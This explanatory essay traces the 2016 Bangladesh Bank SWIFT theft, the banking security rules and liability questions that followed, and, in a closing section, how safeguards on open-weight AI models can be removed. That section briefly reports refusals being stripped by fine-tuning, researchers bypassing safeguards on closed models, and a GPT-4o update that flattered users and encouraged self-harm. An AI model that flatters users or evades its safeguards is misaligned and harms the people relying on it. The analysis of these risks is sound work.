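The payment changed who owed money to whom, without moving any cash. Beforehand, the New York Fed owed Bangladesh Bank $25 million. Afterwards, the Fed owed the money to Citibank, Citibank owed it to RCBC, and RCBC owed it to Vasquez. Recovering the money would require help from banks further down the chain and would work only if Vasquez had not yet withdrawn it.

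Vasquez did not exist, and nobody at Bangladesh Bank had approved the order. The New York Fed could verify that the message came from Bangladesh Bank's connection to SWIFT but not who had typed it. The FBI agent Nathan Shields (2018) describes the thieves' messages in *Criminal Complaint* as authenticated but not authorised. Route origin checks also cannot show who is using a network number.

### Before the theft

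According to Shields, the thieves began looking into banks in Bangladesh in October 2014. In early 2015 they emailed Bangladesh Bank's staff, posing as a job applicant, and at least three of the bank's computers tried to download the file linked in the emails. By March they had a foothold in the network, and by the end of January 2016 they had reached the computers that handled SWIFT messages.

Bangladesh Bank was poorly defended. A Bangladeshi police forensics official told Reuters reporters Das and Spicer that the bank had no firewall and had used second-hand $10 switches to connect the computers linked to SWIFT.

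Somebody was also preparing accounts to receive the money. On 15 May 2015 RCBC's branch in Jupiter Street, Manila, opened five dollar accounts in false names, each with a deposit of $500. RCBC automatically sends new customers a thank-you letter, and four of the five came back undeliverable. RCBC's rules required the branch to follow this up, but the accounts stayed open and unused for almost nine months.

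### Three weekends

The thieves sent the orders on the evening of Thursday 4 February, after Bangladesh Bank had closed for the weekend. The table shows when each bank was open.

| | Thu 4 | Fri 5 | Sat 6 | Sun 7 | Mon 8 | Tue 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dhaka | Open | Weekend | Weekend | Open | Open | Open |
| New York | Open | Open | Weekend | Weekend | Open | Open |
| Manila | Open | Open | Weekend | Weekend | Chinese New Year | Open |

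After Thursday, the three had no working day in common until the following Tuesday.

The first order reached New York just after 9:55 a.m., when it was 8:55 p.m. in Dhaka. Das and Spicer count 35 orders, all of which the New York Fed rejected because they did not name an intermediary bank. The thieves added the names and sent all 35 again. In its complaint, Bangladesh Bank instead counts 36 orders in the first batch, one of them complete, and 34 in the second. On either count, the New York Fed ended up with 35 usable orders. It paid five, worth $101 million, and held thirty, worth $850 million.

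The orders looked nothing like Bangladesh Bank's normal business. In the eight months to January 2016 it had sent the New York Fed 285 orders, about 36 a month, and none was for a payment to an individual, according to a source close to the bank. Now roughly a month's worth had arrived in a few hours, and most were for payments to individuals. Credit card companies look for unusual patterns as payments happen, but the New York Fed usually looked the next day. Its staff mainly checked an order's format and authentication, and whether it broke US sanctions or money-laundering rules.

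At the end of Thursday, New York Fed staff sent a SWIFT message asking about twelve of the orders. It was nearly 4 a.m. on Friday in Dhaka, and the thieves had disabled the printer that printed incoming messages. The official on duty that morning found no printouts, assumed the printer had broken down again and went home at about 11:15. On Friday the New York Fed sent two more messages, one about four of the payments it had already made and one about the thirty it was holding. It did not try to reach Dhaka any other way.

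Bangladesh Bank's staff got the messages to print at around 12:30 p.m. on Saturday and realised what had happened. Their SWIFT system was still not working properly, so they sent three emails to an address on the New York Fed's website, telephoned and sent a fax, but all these contacts were for weekdays only. On Monday they got SWIFT working and asked the New York Fed to recall the money. That evening, New York time, the New York Fed told them it had alerted the correspondent banks. It has since set up a 24-hour emergency line for its account holders.

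### Why thirty orders stopped

The New York Fed said it held the thirty orders for an economic sanctions review, and that no one considered them potentially fraudulent until afterwards (Bentley, 2016, *The New York Fed Came This Close to Stopping the $81 Million*). This explanation is easier to believe because it reflects poorly on the New York Fed. A sanctions review checks for people and companies that US law forbids banks to deal with, but it does not check whether the customer sent the orders.

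Das and Spicer found that the word "Jupiter" had caused the most alarm. RCBC's branch was in Jupiter Street, and "Jupiter" was also the name of an oil tanker and a shipping company under US sanctions against Iran. A person familiar with the New York Fed's handling of the orders called it a "total fluke" that the Fed had not paid the whole $951 million.

This does not explain why the New York Fed treated the five orders differently from the thirty. The four orders it paid to Manila also contained the word Jupiter, and Das and Spicer's sources said the name raised the alarm on Friday, a day after those payments. Perhaps the software paid five orders automatically and set the rest aside, and staff noticed the name when they read the orders that had been set aside. It is unclear why the software would have separated them this way, and the New York Fed declined to comment.

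Two other explanations appeared in the press. A Bangladesh Bank document quoted in Gulf Times' *Fed had major lapse in robbery* attributes the block to missing details about the recipients. This may come from confusing the block with the first rejection, which was due to missing intermediary banks. Lincoln Daily News' *Before massive Bangladesh heist, New York Fed feared such cyber attacks* mentions a typing error and the unusual number of payments to private parties. That explanation is at least partly right, since Thursday's message to Dhaka included a question about payments to individuals. All the sources agree on the outcome, and the New York Fed's own account is the best evidence for the cause, so a check designed for another purpose probably stopped 89% of the money the thieves requested.

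### The $20 million that came back

One of the five payments was for $20 million to a Sri Lankan charity, the "Shalika Fundation". According to The Daily Star's *How millions from the Bangladesh Bank heist disappeared*, the misspelling prompted both an intermediary, Deutsche Bank, and the Sri Lankan bank, Pan Asia, to contact Bangladesh Bank. The complaint credits only Pan Asia and adds that its staff also found the sum unusually large. The money went back to Bangladesh Bank's account.

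### The $81 million that reached Manila

The other four payments, of $6 million, $30 million, $20 million and $25 million, left the New York Fed between 12:26 and 1:02 p.m. on Thursday. They passed through Wells Fargo, Bank of New York Mellon and Citibank and reached four of the five false accounts on Friday. Most of what is known about the next few days comes from allegations in Bangladesh Bank's complaint. RCBC denies taking part in the theft.

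At 3:13 on Friday afternoon, $22.7 million moved from one of the false accounts to another account, which the branch had opened thirteen minutes earlier. At 5:49 a manager in RCBC's settlements department reported the transfers as suspicious, and at about 7 p.m. RCBC placed a hold on the accounts. A senior executive had the hold lifted by 7:30. The branch manager had told the bank's sales directors that the account holders were wealthy, long-standing customers who were expecting the money.

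On Monday, while RCBC was closed for the holiday, Bangladesh Bank sent it urgent requests to stop three of the payments. RCBC had been logged off SWIFT since early Sunday, so its staff first saw the requests at 9:11 on Tuesday morning. About $58 million of the $81 million was still in the four accounts then, and nearly all of it left between 10:24 and 11:37. RCBC froze the accounts at 3:31 that afternoon, when they held $68,000. It then told Bangladesh Bank that it had placed the "remaining proceeds" on hold, without saying how little was left.

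Even then, much of the money was in other accounts at RCBC, and some of it stayed there until Thursday. A remittance company called Philrem exchanged nearly all of the money for Philippine pesos and sent it on. About $29 million went to the company that runs the Solaire casino and about $21 million to Eastern Hawaii Leisure, another casino business. Philrem's owners said that they had delivered the remaining $31 million or so in cash. Kim Wong, a casino operator who received some of the cash, testified that Philrem had delivered about $17 million less than that.

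Philippine money-laundering law did not cover casinos at the time. At the Solaire casino, gamblers exchanged the stolen money for chips and played with them for more than a month. On 10 March the casino ended the games and confiscated chips worth about 107 million pesos, a little over $2 million.

### Who could have stopped the money

| Institution | Its chance to stop the money | What it did |
|---|---|---|
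| Bangladesh Bank | It controlled the computers that sent the orders | Left them poorly protected, took the dead printer for a fault, and raised the alarm on Saturday |
| SWIFT | It carried every order | Verified that the orders came from Bangladesh Bank's system, which was true |
| New York Fed | It held the account | Paid five orders, held thirty, and used only SWIFT to contact Dhaka |
| Wells Fargo, Bank of New York Mellon, Citibank | They handled the Manila payments | Passed them on |
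| Deutsche Bank, Pan Asia | They handled the Sri Lankan payment | Questioned the misspelling, and Pan Asia returned the money |
| RCBC | It held the false accounts | Placed a hold, lifted it within 45 minutes, and froze the accounts after they had emptied |
| Philrem | It changed the money into pesos | Sent it to casinos and delivered cash |
| Solaire | It sold the chips | Allowed play until 10 March, then confiscated what was left |

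In June 2016 Lamar Smith, chairman of the US House Science Committee, opened an inquiry. His letter to the New York Fed, quoted by Fortune (2016), described Bangladesh Bank's systems as the apparent "weak link". That is a fair description of where the thieves got in, but SWIFT has so many members that some are bound to be careless. If each of 11,000 institutions had a one-in-a-thousand chance of a breach in a year, the chance that none suffered one would be less than one in 50,000. The safety of the money therefore depended mostly on the checks made after a breach.

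Several of these failed together because they depended on the same fact. The New York Fed relied on SWIFT's authentication. It sent the money to American banks, which sent it on to RCBC, so each sender looked more respectable than the one before. The New York Fed also held that its clients and SWIFT were mainly responsible for preventing unauthorised transfers. The bag carrying the bomb that destroyed Pan Am flight 103 got through two airports in much the same way.

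The checks that worked, even briefly, depended on the contents of the payment rather than on who had sent it. A scan for sanctioned names stopped most of the money, bank staff noticed a misspelt word, and a manager in Manila wondered why millions of dollars had arrived in accounts that nobody had ever used. The New York Fed could have added a similar, simple check by telephoning the client before the first payment to any individual. By the Bangladeshi source's count, this would have delayed none of the previous 285 orders and caught all four payments to Manila. However, such a rule is easy to design after the event, and other central banks may pay individuals more often.

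RCBC is harder to classify. If Bangladesh Bank is right that people at RCBC were part of the plot, the bank was a second place where the thieves had got in, and a better check in Manila would have had to be outside it. If RCBC is right, it was a check that failed because its staff ignored warnings. Either way, the executive who had the hold lifted could overrule the people who had noticed something wrong.

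### Who bore the loss

Most of the loss fell on Bangladesh Bank, and through it on the Bangladeshi public, whose reserves it manages. Wong returned about $15 million in 2016, some of it in cash to officials in Manila, as an Associated Press photograph in Courthouse News shows. Apart from that and the $68,000 left in the false accounts, nearly $66 million is missing. The Philippine central bank fined RCBC one billion pesos, about $20 million, which RCBC paid, but none of that money went to Bangladesh Bank.

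The theft differed from the YouTube and Hetzner hijacks, in which the losses fell mainly on people who had not made the mistake. A forged order from Bangladesh Bank takes money only from Bangladesh Bank's own account, not other central banks'. The bank therefore already had a strong reason to protect itself, but that did not make up for a lack of skill, money or attention, and it still had no firewall.

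The banks that could have stopped the money on the way had the weakest incentives to do so. The New York Fed paid the thieves from its customer's account rather than its own. RCBC took about $50,600 in fees from the four accounts on the day the money arrived, and Bangladesh Bank alleges that RCBC earned much more from exchanging currency. This is also a security externality, because a stronger check at either bank would mainly have protected Bangladesh Bank, just as a filter at PCCW would mainly have protected YouTube. Making the New York Fed refund every forged order would correct its incentive but weaken Bangladesh Bank's incentive to protect itself, which is the problem Varian found with strict liability when protection depends on both sides.

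Other members of the network suffered some harm too, though less directly. Every bank that receives a SWIFT message now has to consider whether it is genuine, and a bank that delays a genuine payment to check harms its customer. Carolyn Maloney, a member of the House committee that oversees the New York Fed, called the theft a threat to people's confidence in the central banking system. SWIFT later imposed security rules on all its members, so even banks that were already careful had to spend money demonstrating their security.

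The same thieves also broke into banks in Vietnam, the Philippines, Africa and Southeast Asia. Shields puts their attempted thefts from 2015 to 2018 at well over $1 billion. They didn't need Bangladesh Bank's network for these attacks, so the bank's lapse did not expose the others the way a careless airline exposes another to a bomb. At most, the thieves learned from stealing $81 million there that their method was profitable.

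### Who blamed whom

Bangladesh Bank first blamed the New York Fed. In an internal document quoted by Fortune (2016), it called the five payments "a major lapse" and considered a lawsuit. It also claimed that mistakes by SWIFT had left it vulnerable. Bangladeshi police thought the thieves might have exploited weaknesses that arose when the bank connected a new domestic payment system in late 2015.

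SWIFT denied responsibility for how a member installs and runs its own system. One of its executives wrote to the bank's governor that the logs indicated a compromised user account inside the bank, and that this was unrelated to the new system. Another said a malicious insider might have helped. A panel appointed by Bangladesh's government later said it also suspected insiders, but gave no details.

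The New York Fed said that SWIFT had fully authenticated the orders. Its executive Richard Dzina said that staff had "acted properly", according to Fortune (2016). *Bangladesh reserve heist* quotes a letter to Maloney in which the New York Fed's general counsel, Thomas Baxter, wrote that the procedures for transfers were meant to enforce sanctions and "are not designed to protect our customers from an unauthorized transfer". If so, the New York Fed had followed its procedures, and Bangladesh Bank had relied on a protection that did not exist.

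RCBC argued in court that the complaint described, at most, a lapse in its protocols for opening accounts. Its president resigned in May 2016, taking "full moral responsibility" but maintaining his innocence. When the Philippine Senate asked why RCBC had not acted on the requests to stop payment, its officials cited bank secrecy law, although RCBC had admitted that the account holders did not exist.

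### North Korea

The United States attributes the theft to hackers working for the North Korean government. In 2018 it charged one of them, Park Jin Hyok, a programmer at a company that Shields describes as a front for the state. Shields links the theft to the destructive 2014 attack on Sony Pictures because the two involved some of the same email accounts, devices and malware, and traces some of the accounts to North Korean internet addresses.

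The thieves also seem to have confused two of their targets. One attempt to log in to Bangladesh Bank's SWIFT computer used the name of a South American currency exchange, which had no account there. The FBI found that a computer at that exchange had tried to contact internet domains run by the same group.

This is good evidence that one group was behind the attacks. The link to the North Korean state is less direct, since it depends on internet addresses and on what Park's employer really was. No court has tested that link at a trial of Park, who, according to the BBC's *The Lazarus heist*, had gone back to North Korea four years before the charges. Foreign hackers could also have had help from inside the bank, so the attribution doesn't settle the question SWIFT raised.

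### Ten years in court

In January 2019, Bangladesh Bank sued RCBC, several of its employees, Philrem, casino businesses and other individuals in a US federal court. It did not sue the New York Fed or SWIFT. On 27 May 2020 it sued again in a New York state court, as InsiderPH's *RCBC appeal denied* reports. By then the New York Fed supported Bangladesh Bank, and the Fed's chief investigator gave a sworn statement about RCBC's accounts at American banks.

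RCBC argued that the case did not belong in New York. The judge, Andrea Masley, disagreed in *Bangladesh Bank v Rizal Commercial Banking Corp* (2023), reasoning that the thieves would have had nowhere to send the stolen money without RCBC's accounts there. A judge at that stage takes the plaintiff's allegations as true, so the ruling was not a finding that RCBC had helped the thieves. In February 2024 an appeals court struck out three of the claims and dropped four RCBC employees from the case, according to the Philippine Daily Inquirer's *RCBC mulls over appeal of NY decision on Bangladesh cyberheist* (2024). The rest of the case went ahead, and in June 2024 RCBC lost its last attempt to have it heard elsewhere.

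Lawyers were still questioning former RCBC managers under oath in late 2025, as an order by Masley (2026) shows. In April 2026 Masley granted RCBC's request to seal its correspondence with the Philippine central bank, along with records of customers and board meetings. The main claims remained undecided.

The criminal investigation in Dhaka has moved even more slowly. In June 2026 Naya Diganta's *আতিউরসহ অভিযুক্ত ৬৪ জন* reported that a draft charge sheet named 64 people, including Atiur Rahman, governor of Bangladesh Bank at the time of the theft. The police have not submitted their final report to the court, and on 25 November 2026 the news site bdnews24 reported that the deadline for it had been pushed back for the hundredth time.

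## 2016 to 2026: banks set a common minimum and drop risky partners

The banks changed their rules much faster than the courts dealt with the theft. In 2016 SWIFT announced a Customer Security Programme for all its members. In FF News' *Customer Security Programme Released by Swift*, it stressed that the thieves had broken into customers' systems, not its network, and its chief executive argued that members could only ensure security collectively. SWIFT could not protect its members' computers itself, so it wrote a minimum standard.

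### The yearly cycle

The standard is a list of controls that SWIFT introduced in April 2017 and revises every year. SWIFT's *Understand Controls* explains that a bank has to keep the computers that handle payment messages separate from the internet and the rest of its own network, limit who can log in to them, watch for unusual activity, and plan for a break-in. Every member must meet the mandatory controls that apply to its type of connection. Advisory controls are recommendations, and new controls usually start as advisory so that members have time to budget for them.

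| Version | Mandatory controls | Advisory controls |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 16 | 11 |
| 2019 | 19 | 10 |
| 2021 | 22 | 9 |
| 2022 | 23 | 9 |
| 2026 | 26 | 6 |

The numbers up to 2022 come from SWIFT's slide presentation *Staying secure and resilient*. Those for 2026 come from the article *80% of major financial institutions failed their initial 2025 Swift CSP assessment* by Deloitte, which sells assessments.

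The total has barely grown since 2021, but SWIFT has steadily made more of its advice mandatory. In 2022 it required members to restrict their payments to what is normal for their business. Such a limit could have blocked the forged orders of February 2016, unless the thieves had found a way to switch it off. In 2026 it extended the mandatory rules to the links between a bank's SWIFT computers and its other systems. According to BDO's *Swift Customer Security Programme v2026*, banks must protect new links at once, and the rule for older ones will probably come in 2028.

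SWIFT publishes each version in July, a year before it takes effect, and members then have six months to report on it. The 2026 version came out in July 2025, and its deadline is 31 December 2026. For a bank, a round goes like this:

1. It works out which controls apply to it and puts them in place.
2. An independent assessor checks them. This can be an outside firm or the bank's own risk, compliance or internal audit department.
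3. The bank submits an attestation, a formal statement of how far it complies with each control. If it fails to meet one, it gives a date by which it will.
4. Partner banks can see whether the attestation exists and can ask to read it.
5. SWIFT may report a bank that has no valid attestation, fails a mandatory control or skips the assessment.

The assessment became compulsory in 2021. Before that, banks could grade themselves. The assessment is lighter than an audit, and a bank's own employees may still carry it out. As a further check, SWIFT picks some members each year for an assessment by outsiders. Deloitte describes the selection as random but says that members SWIFT considers risky are more likely to be chosen.

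Partner banks can ask to see the details of a bank's attestation, but under SWIFT's *Updates to the Policy provide further clarity and additional information*, each bank decides whether to share them. By contrast, the players who learned to cooperate in Riedl and colleagues' experiment could look up everyone's past effort without asking. Even so, requests rose by more than 45% in 2021, and 28% of them came from banks that had never sent one before.

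Supervisors get more information. SWIFT's *Submit KYC-Security Attestation* describes an application that shows them in real time which of their banks are non-compliant, including banks that connect through a non-compliant service provider. If a member has no supervisor, as is true of many companies, SWIFT may report the member's non-compliance to its partners instead. A new member has to attest before it can connect. For existing members, the only listed consequences of non-compliance are reports to others, not disconnection.

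### How many comply

SWIFT announced that 89% of members had attested by the first deadline, in December 2017. In 2024, the latest year with figures, 94% of members had valid attestations and 91% of those had used an independent assessment, according to SWIFT's *Annual review 2024*. About 86% therefore had both, which left roughly one member in seven, or more than 1,600 institutions, without a valid attestation or an independent check of it. The corresponding figures for 2021 were 89% and 94%, according to SWIFT's *Cybersecurity is a community effort* (2022), so about 84% had both.

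SWIFT adds that the members with valid attestations send over 99% of its traffic. But a member that sends few messages can still be a target, because thieves need only an account with money in it. Bangladesh Bank, for example, sent the New York Fed only a few dozen orders a month, while SWIFT carries more than 53 million messages a day. If the 6% of members without valid attestations were ten times as likely to suffer a break-in as the others, they would account for 39% of all break-ins.

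An attestation also doesn't mean that a bank meets every control. According to SWIFT's slides, the average share of members complying with each control rose from 77% in January 2018 to 94% a year later and 97% in January 2021. Most of the rise came in 2018, the first year in which members had to comply with the controls as well as declare how far they did. All these figures are self-reported, because they predate the compulsory assessments.

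Many banks can have at least one gap even when average compliance with each control is high. If a bank has a 94% chance of meeting each of 26 mandatory controls, and the chances are independent, it will meet all of them only 20% of the time. This may explain how SWIFT's figures fit with Deloitte's finding that 80% of the large institutions it examined in 2025 failed at first. After repairs, 10% still failed. Deloitte's clients are not a random sample, and the firm benefits if banks worry about failing, but the drop suggests the assessments make banks fix problems.

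### The central banks' strategy

Central banks wanted rules for every large payment system, since SWIFT is only one of the networks involved. Their standard-setting body, the Committee on Payments and Market Infrastructures (CPMI), formed a task force in September 2016 and published the strategy *Reducing the risk of wholesale payments fraud related to endpoint security* in May 2018. An endpoint is any point where two parties, such as two banks or a bank and SWIFT, exchange payment instructions. The term therefore covers both entry points and checks on the path.

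Sweet (2019) explains in the talk *Reducing the risk of wholesale payments fraud related to endpoint security* why the committee did not leave the matter to each bank. If a breach at one bank leads others to hold back payments, unsettled payments pile up, banks waiting for money run short, and the trouble can spread to the wider economy. Sweet calls these effects externalities and says the strategy is meant to make members take them into account.

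The strategy has seven elements. Operators and their members should understand the risks they face together, set security requirements, encourage one another to follow them, use tools that prevent and detect fraud, respond quickly, share information, and keep the rules up to date. These elements are broad, but the accompanying practices are more specific, and several address failures at Bangladesh Bank and the New York Fed.

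- Operators send each bank a list of the payments it has made by a separate route. Thieves who control the bank's SWIFT computers, and its printer, can't suppress that list.
- Operators and banks keep emergency telephone lines open at all hours and agree in advance whom to call.
- A bank blocks its own payments above a certain amount, to unfamiliar payees or outside certain hours.
- The operator sets these limits at their strictest, and each bank then loosens them to suit its business.

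Default settings matter most for careless banks. A bank that never looks at its settings has no protection if the system starts with no limits, but strict default limits protect it without any extra effort, which raises the minimum level of security among banks. Strict limits also force someone to think about the settings when the bank makes its first unusual payment.

Speed is essential because the strategy leaves settled payments final. A warning after settlement can prompt a request for the money but can't undo the payment.

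All of this binds a bank only once its own operator or supervisor adopts it. The committee's members committed to promoting the strategy, checked progress with a survey in 2019, and published a toolkit for other central banks that October. The practices are options to choose from, and Sweet notes that some won't suit every country.

### Whether thefts fell

Thefts through bank terminals continued while SWIFT was introducing its controls. In October 2017 thieves sent orders for about $60 million from Far Eastern International Bank in Taiwan, which recovered nearly all of the money. In May 2018 thieves took about $10 million from Banco de Chile while its staff were dealing with malware that had disabled thousands of computers. American agencies warned in August 2020 that North Korean hackers had resumed sending fraudulent transfers from banks in several countries.

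Some frauds involve no hacking. Punjab National Bank in India disclosed in February 2018 that employees in Mumbai had used its SWIFT terminal to guarantee nearly $2 billion of loans without recording the guarantees in the bank's main system. India's central bank had told banks to tighten their controls on SWIFT, and in 2019 it fined 36 of them for failing to comply. SWIFT relies on this kind of pressure when it reports members to supervisors.

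Few thefts on the scale of 2016 have become public since, but there is little evidence that the programme is responsible, and it comes from SWIFT itself. In its 2022 review, SWIFT reported significant results, citing attestation rates and a list of new tools but no figures for thefts. In an earlier report covered by FF News, SWIFT said that banks were detecting a growing share of attempted attacks, and one of its executives credited SWIFT products, including its Payment Controls Service. Attackers were still hiding inside banks for weeks before attacking.

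Outsiders would find it hard to do better, because almost all members entered the programme at the same time, leaving no comparable group of banks that stayed out. A useful test would compare break-ins at banks that met a given control with break-ins at banks that did not. Only SWIFT is likely to hold records of both controls and break-ins, and victims often keep quiet.

Another explanation for a fall in bank thefts is that the thieves found something better to steal. North Korean hackers have turned to cryptocurrency exchanges, where no correspondent bank can hold a payment. The FBI blamed them for taking about $1.5 billion from the exchange Bybit in February 2025, more than eighteen times what reached Manila. Better security at banks may have encouraged the move, but the larger sums would probably have been enough on their own.

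### Banco del Austro against Wells Fargo

SWIFT's rules focus on the bank that sends an order. Who bears the loss from a false order largely determines whether the receiving bank has to do more than check SWIFT's authentication. A New York court came close to deciding this question in a case involving Banco del Austro, an Ecuadorian bank.

In 2015 hackers broke into Banco del Austro's computers and sent transfer orders to Wells Fargo, which held the Ecuadorian bank's dollars. Finextra's *Ecuador bank gets nod to proceed with suit against Wells Fargo* reports that Wells Fargo approved at least twelve transfers, totaling $12 million, to accounts in Hong Kong. Banco del Austro sued, arguing that Wells Fargo should have stopped the transfers.

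New York law by default places the loss on the bank that carried out the order. According to course notes from the University at Buffalo School of Law, the bank owes no refund if its customer authorised the order. It also owes no refund for a forged order if the two had agreed on a "commercially reasonable" security procedure and the bank followed it in good faith.

A judge decides what is commercially reasonable. The statute, which Freshfields' *The future of wire transfers depends on a US discovery dispute* quotes, lists what to consider:

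- the customer's wishes, as expressed to the bank
- what the bank knows about the customer, including the size, type and frequency of its usual orders
- other procedures that the bank offered
- the procedures that similar banks and customers generally use

Banco del Austro's contract with Wells Fargo required only SWIFT's authentication, and Judge Lewis Kaplan of the federal court in Manhattan dismissed the claims for breach of contract and negligence. In *Banco Del Austro, S.A., v. Wells Fargo Bank, N.A* (S.D.N.Y. 2016), he let the claim under the statute continue, declining to rule at that stage that "use of the Swift system, with nothing more" was commercially reasonable for this customer. One reason, according to Freshfields' *SDNY's Kaplan denies Wells Fargo's motion to dismiss in SWIFT hack case*, was that the contract relied on SWIFT's user manual, which was not yet before him.

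He never had to decide because the two banks settled in February 2018, as PYMNTS's *Wells Fargo Settles With Ecuadorian Bank Over 2015 Cyber Heist Case* reports. Freshfields' *Who pays for SWIFT hacks* concluded that the question of who pays would not be answered soon.

The statute works much like the negligence rule that Varian recommended, but the receiving bank has to know what standard it must meet, and the settlement left banks to guess. Suppose that a check for unusual payments would cost the receiving bank $50,000 a year and prevent a 1% annual chance of a $12 million theft, an expected loss of $120,000. The check is worthwhile for the two banks together. But if the receiving bank thinks there is a 30% chance that a court would find its procedure unreasonable without the check, its own expected saving is only $36,000. It will pay for the check only if it puts that chance above about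 42%.

The statute's criteria also conflict. The one about a customer's usual orders favours a bank that notices when a customer behaves strangely, while the one about general practice favours a bank that does what others do. If every correspondent trusts SWIFT's authentication, then trusting it is general practice, and no correspondent gains in court by being more careful than the rest.

### Why correspondents leave

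A correspondent can avoid the problem by closing the customer's account, and many have. *On the global retreat of correspondent banks* (Rice, von Peter and Boar, 2020) reports that the number of active correspondent banks in SWIFT's payment data fell by about 20% between 2011 and 2018, although the value of payments rose. The number of country pairs with a direct link fell by roughly a tenth.

The decline in correspondent relationships began years before the theft from Bangladesh Bank. In a 2015 World Bank survey, about half of the banking authorities and three-quarters of the large international banks reported a fall in these relationships. The main reasons were low profits and the cost and risk of complying with rules on money laundering and sanctions. Correspondents had seen how large the penalties could be. HSBC agreed to pay about $1.9 billion in 2012 over money laundering and sanctions,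 and BNP Paribas agreed to pay almost $9 billion in 2014 over sanctions alone.

The law gives correspondents little reason to close accounts because of hacking. If a thief forges a customer's order and the correspondent followed a reasonable procedure, the customer loses the money. If the customer launders money through the account, the correspondent pays the fine. Banks respond to the losses they bear themselves, so a small bank is more likely to lose its dollar account over weak money-laundering controls than over a missing firewall.

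The costs also matter most for small accounts. Suppose a New York bank earns $60,000 a year from an island bank's account, and spends $50,000 checking the island bank's owners, customers and payments, which would cost the same for a bank of any size. That leaves $10,000. A 1 in 5,000 chance each year of a $100 million fine adds an expected cost of $20,000, so the account loses money. If the island bank halved the risk by improving its controls, the account would only break even. A customer that brings in $600,000 could be several times riskier and still be worth keeping.

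A bank learns little from being excluded in this way. Excluded players in Riedl and colleagues' experiment could earn their way back, but an island bank can make every effort and stay excluded because it is small. Risk does play a part, as Rice and colleagues found larger declines in countries with poor governance and weak controls on illicit money. But a well-run bank in such a country can lose its account because of its neighbours' lapses.

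The Caribbean and the Pacific islands were among the regions that lost most. Several banks in Belize, including the largest, lost American correspondents in 2015 and 2016. A country with few banks may depend on one or two correspondents to pay for imports and to receive money from tourists and from relatives abroad. In Tonga, money from relatives abroad is worth more than 30% of national income, and higher transfer fees reduce what families receive.

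### Strict entry or a way to stay in

The argument for strict entry rules is that careless members won't change unless breaking the rules has consequences. SWIFT's own figures partly support this, since average compliance with each control rose by 17 points in the year compliance became mandatory. Its strongest penalty, disconnecting a bank, has served governments' foreign policy. SWIFT cut off Iranian banks in 2012 and several Russian ones in 2022 because European sanctions required it, but it has not made weak security a routine reason to disconnect a bank.

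The argument against dropping risky banks is that their customers still need to send money. The Financial Action Task Force, which sets the international standards on money laundering, warned in 2014 that closing accounts wholesale could push people into channels with less regulation or none. Customers may carry cash, use informal dealers or buy cryptocurrency, and then no bank screens the payment. An excluded bank can also open an account with another bank that still has a correspondent. Its payments still reach New York, but the correspondent knows less about who sent them. Dropping a risky partner therefore works only if the remaining partners drop it too.

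The amount of money that has moved into such channels is hard to establish because they keep few records. The argument is stronger for money laundering, where the aim is to see the payments, than for theft. A bank with no dollar account abroad has no dollars there for a hacker to steal, though its customers may lose money in other ways.

The practices in the CPMI's strategy include options between full access and expulsion. An operator can require a plan to repair the weakness, set a deadline, tell the supervisor, and limit the bank's access if it still does nothing. A correspondent can keep a risky customer but pay only payees on an approved list, and telephone before paying anyone else. This strengthens the correspondent's checks without fixing the customer's weak security. The checks cost the correspondent money on an account that may already be unprofitable, so someone else may have to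 pay for them.

Nauru, a Pacific island state of about 12,000 people, found a new bank after Australia's Bendigo Bank, whose agency was its only banking service, decided to leave. Under a December 2024 treaty, Australia agreed to support Nauru's budget and policing, and Australia's Commonwealth Bank took over the service in 2025. In return, Australia gained a say over Nauru's security agreements with other countries. Australia's motive was plainly strategic, and most countries that lose their correspondent banks have less to offer.

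## 2023 to 2026: open-weight AI models and the least careful developer

A correspondent bank can close the account of a bank it considers careless, and SWIFT can report a member that breaks its rules. AI developers have no similar power over one another. A company can release a model without joining a network, so other developers can't exclude it if its model helps criminals.

An AI model consists mainly of its weights, the numbers that are set during training and determine the model's answers. Some developers, such as Anthropic, keep the weights on computers they control, and customers send requests to the model. Others publish the weights, so anyone can download the model, run it on their own machines and modify it. Meta did this with Llama 2 in 2023, and the strongest open-weight models now come from Chinese companies such as DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai.

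### What the developer gives up

In April 2025 OpenAI updated its model GPT-4o, and outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to the previous version. Four months later it published the weights of another model, gpt-oss-120b, which people have since downloaded more than 3 million times a month. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, point out that OpenAI can't reverse this release in the same way. It could publish a corrected version, but anyone with the old one could keep using and sharing it.

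Developers train most models to refuse dangerous requests. Developers who keep their weights private also filter requests and answers, watch for suspicious customers and close their accounts. People who run a model on their own machines can switch off the filters and remove the refusals with further training. Casper and colleagues report that people have altered thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable their safeguards. In the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) note that many users have neither the skill nor a reason to do this. Users without the skill can still run an altered copy that somebody else has published.

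According to a November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues), modified open-weight image generators have become the most common tools for making AI-generated child sexual abuse material.

Safeguards on closed models can also be bypassed. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* (2026) reports that the non-profit Far.ai found hundreds of general ways around those of xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. Unlike developers of open-weight models, xAI and Google can repair their models for every user at once.

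### The least protected model that is good enough

On Anarchia, the lowest dyke floods everyone. An AI model with no safeguards at all is harmless if it can't do what the attacker needs, so only models above a certain level of capability count. For a task that needs capability c, protection equals that of the least protected model with at least capability c:

protection(c) = the smallest sᵢ among models with aᵢ ≥ c

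aᵢ is the capability of model i, and sᵢ is the share of misuse attempts that its safeguards stop. This is the weakest-link rule, restricted to the models that are capable enough for the task.

Take three invented models. Alder and Birch have private weights, and Cedar is open-weight.

| Model | Capability | Misuse attempts stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Alder | 90 | 95% |
| Birch | 75 | 80% |
| Cedar | 60 | 5% |

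Alder, Birch and Cedar can all do a task that needs a capability of 50, so an attacker will choose Cedar, the least protected, and protection is 5%. Cedar can't do a task that needs 70, so the attacker will use Birch, and protection is 80%. Only Alder can do a task that needs 85, so protection is 95%.

If Alder's developer improves its safeguards until they stop 99% of attempts, this helps only with tasks that need more than 75, because a criminal whose task needs 50 still uses Cedar.

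Suppose that five months after Alder came out, Cedar's developer publishes a new version with a capability of 90. Protection falls to 5% for all three tasks, although Alder's safeguards work as well as before. Those safeguards protected everyone against the hardest task for the five months that Alder was ahead, which gave defenders time to prepare. If the task is finding flaws in widely used software, for example, software companies can use Alder to find and fix the flaws before attackers do.

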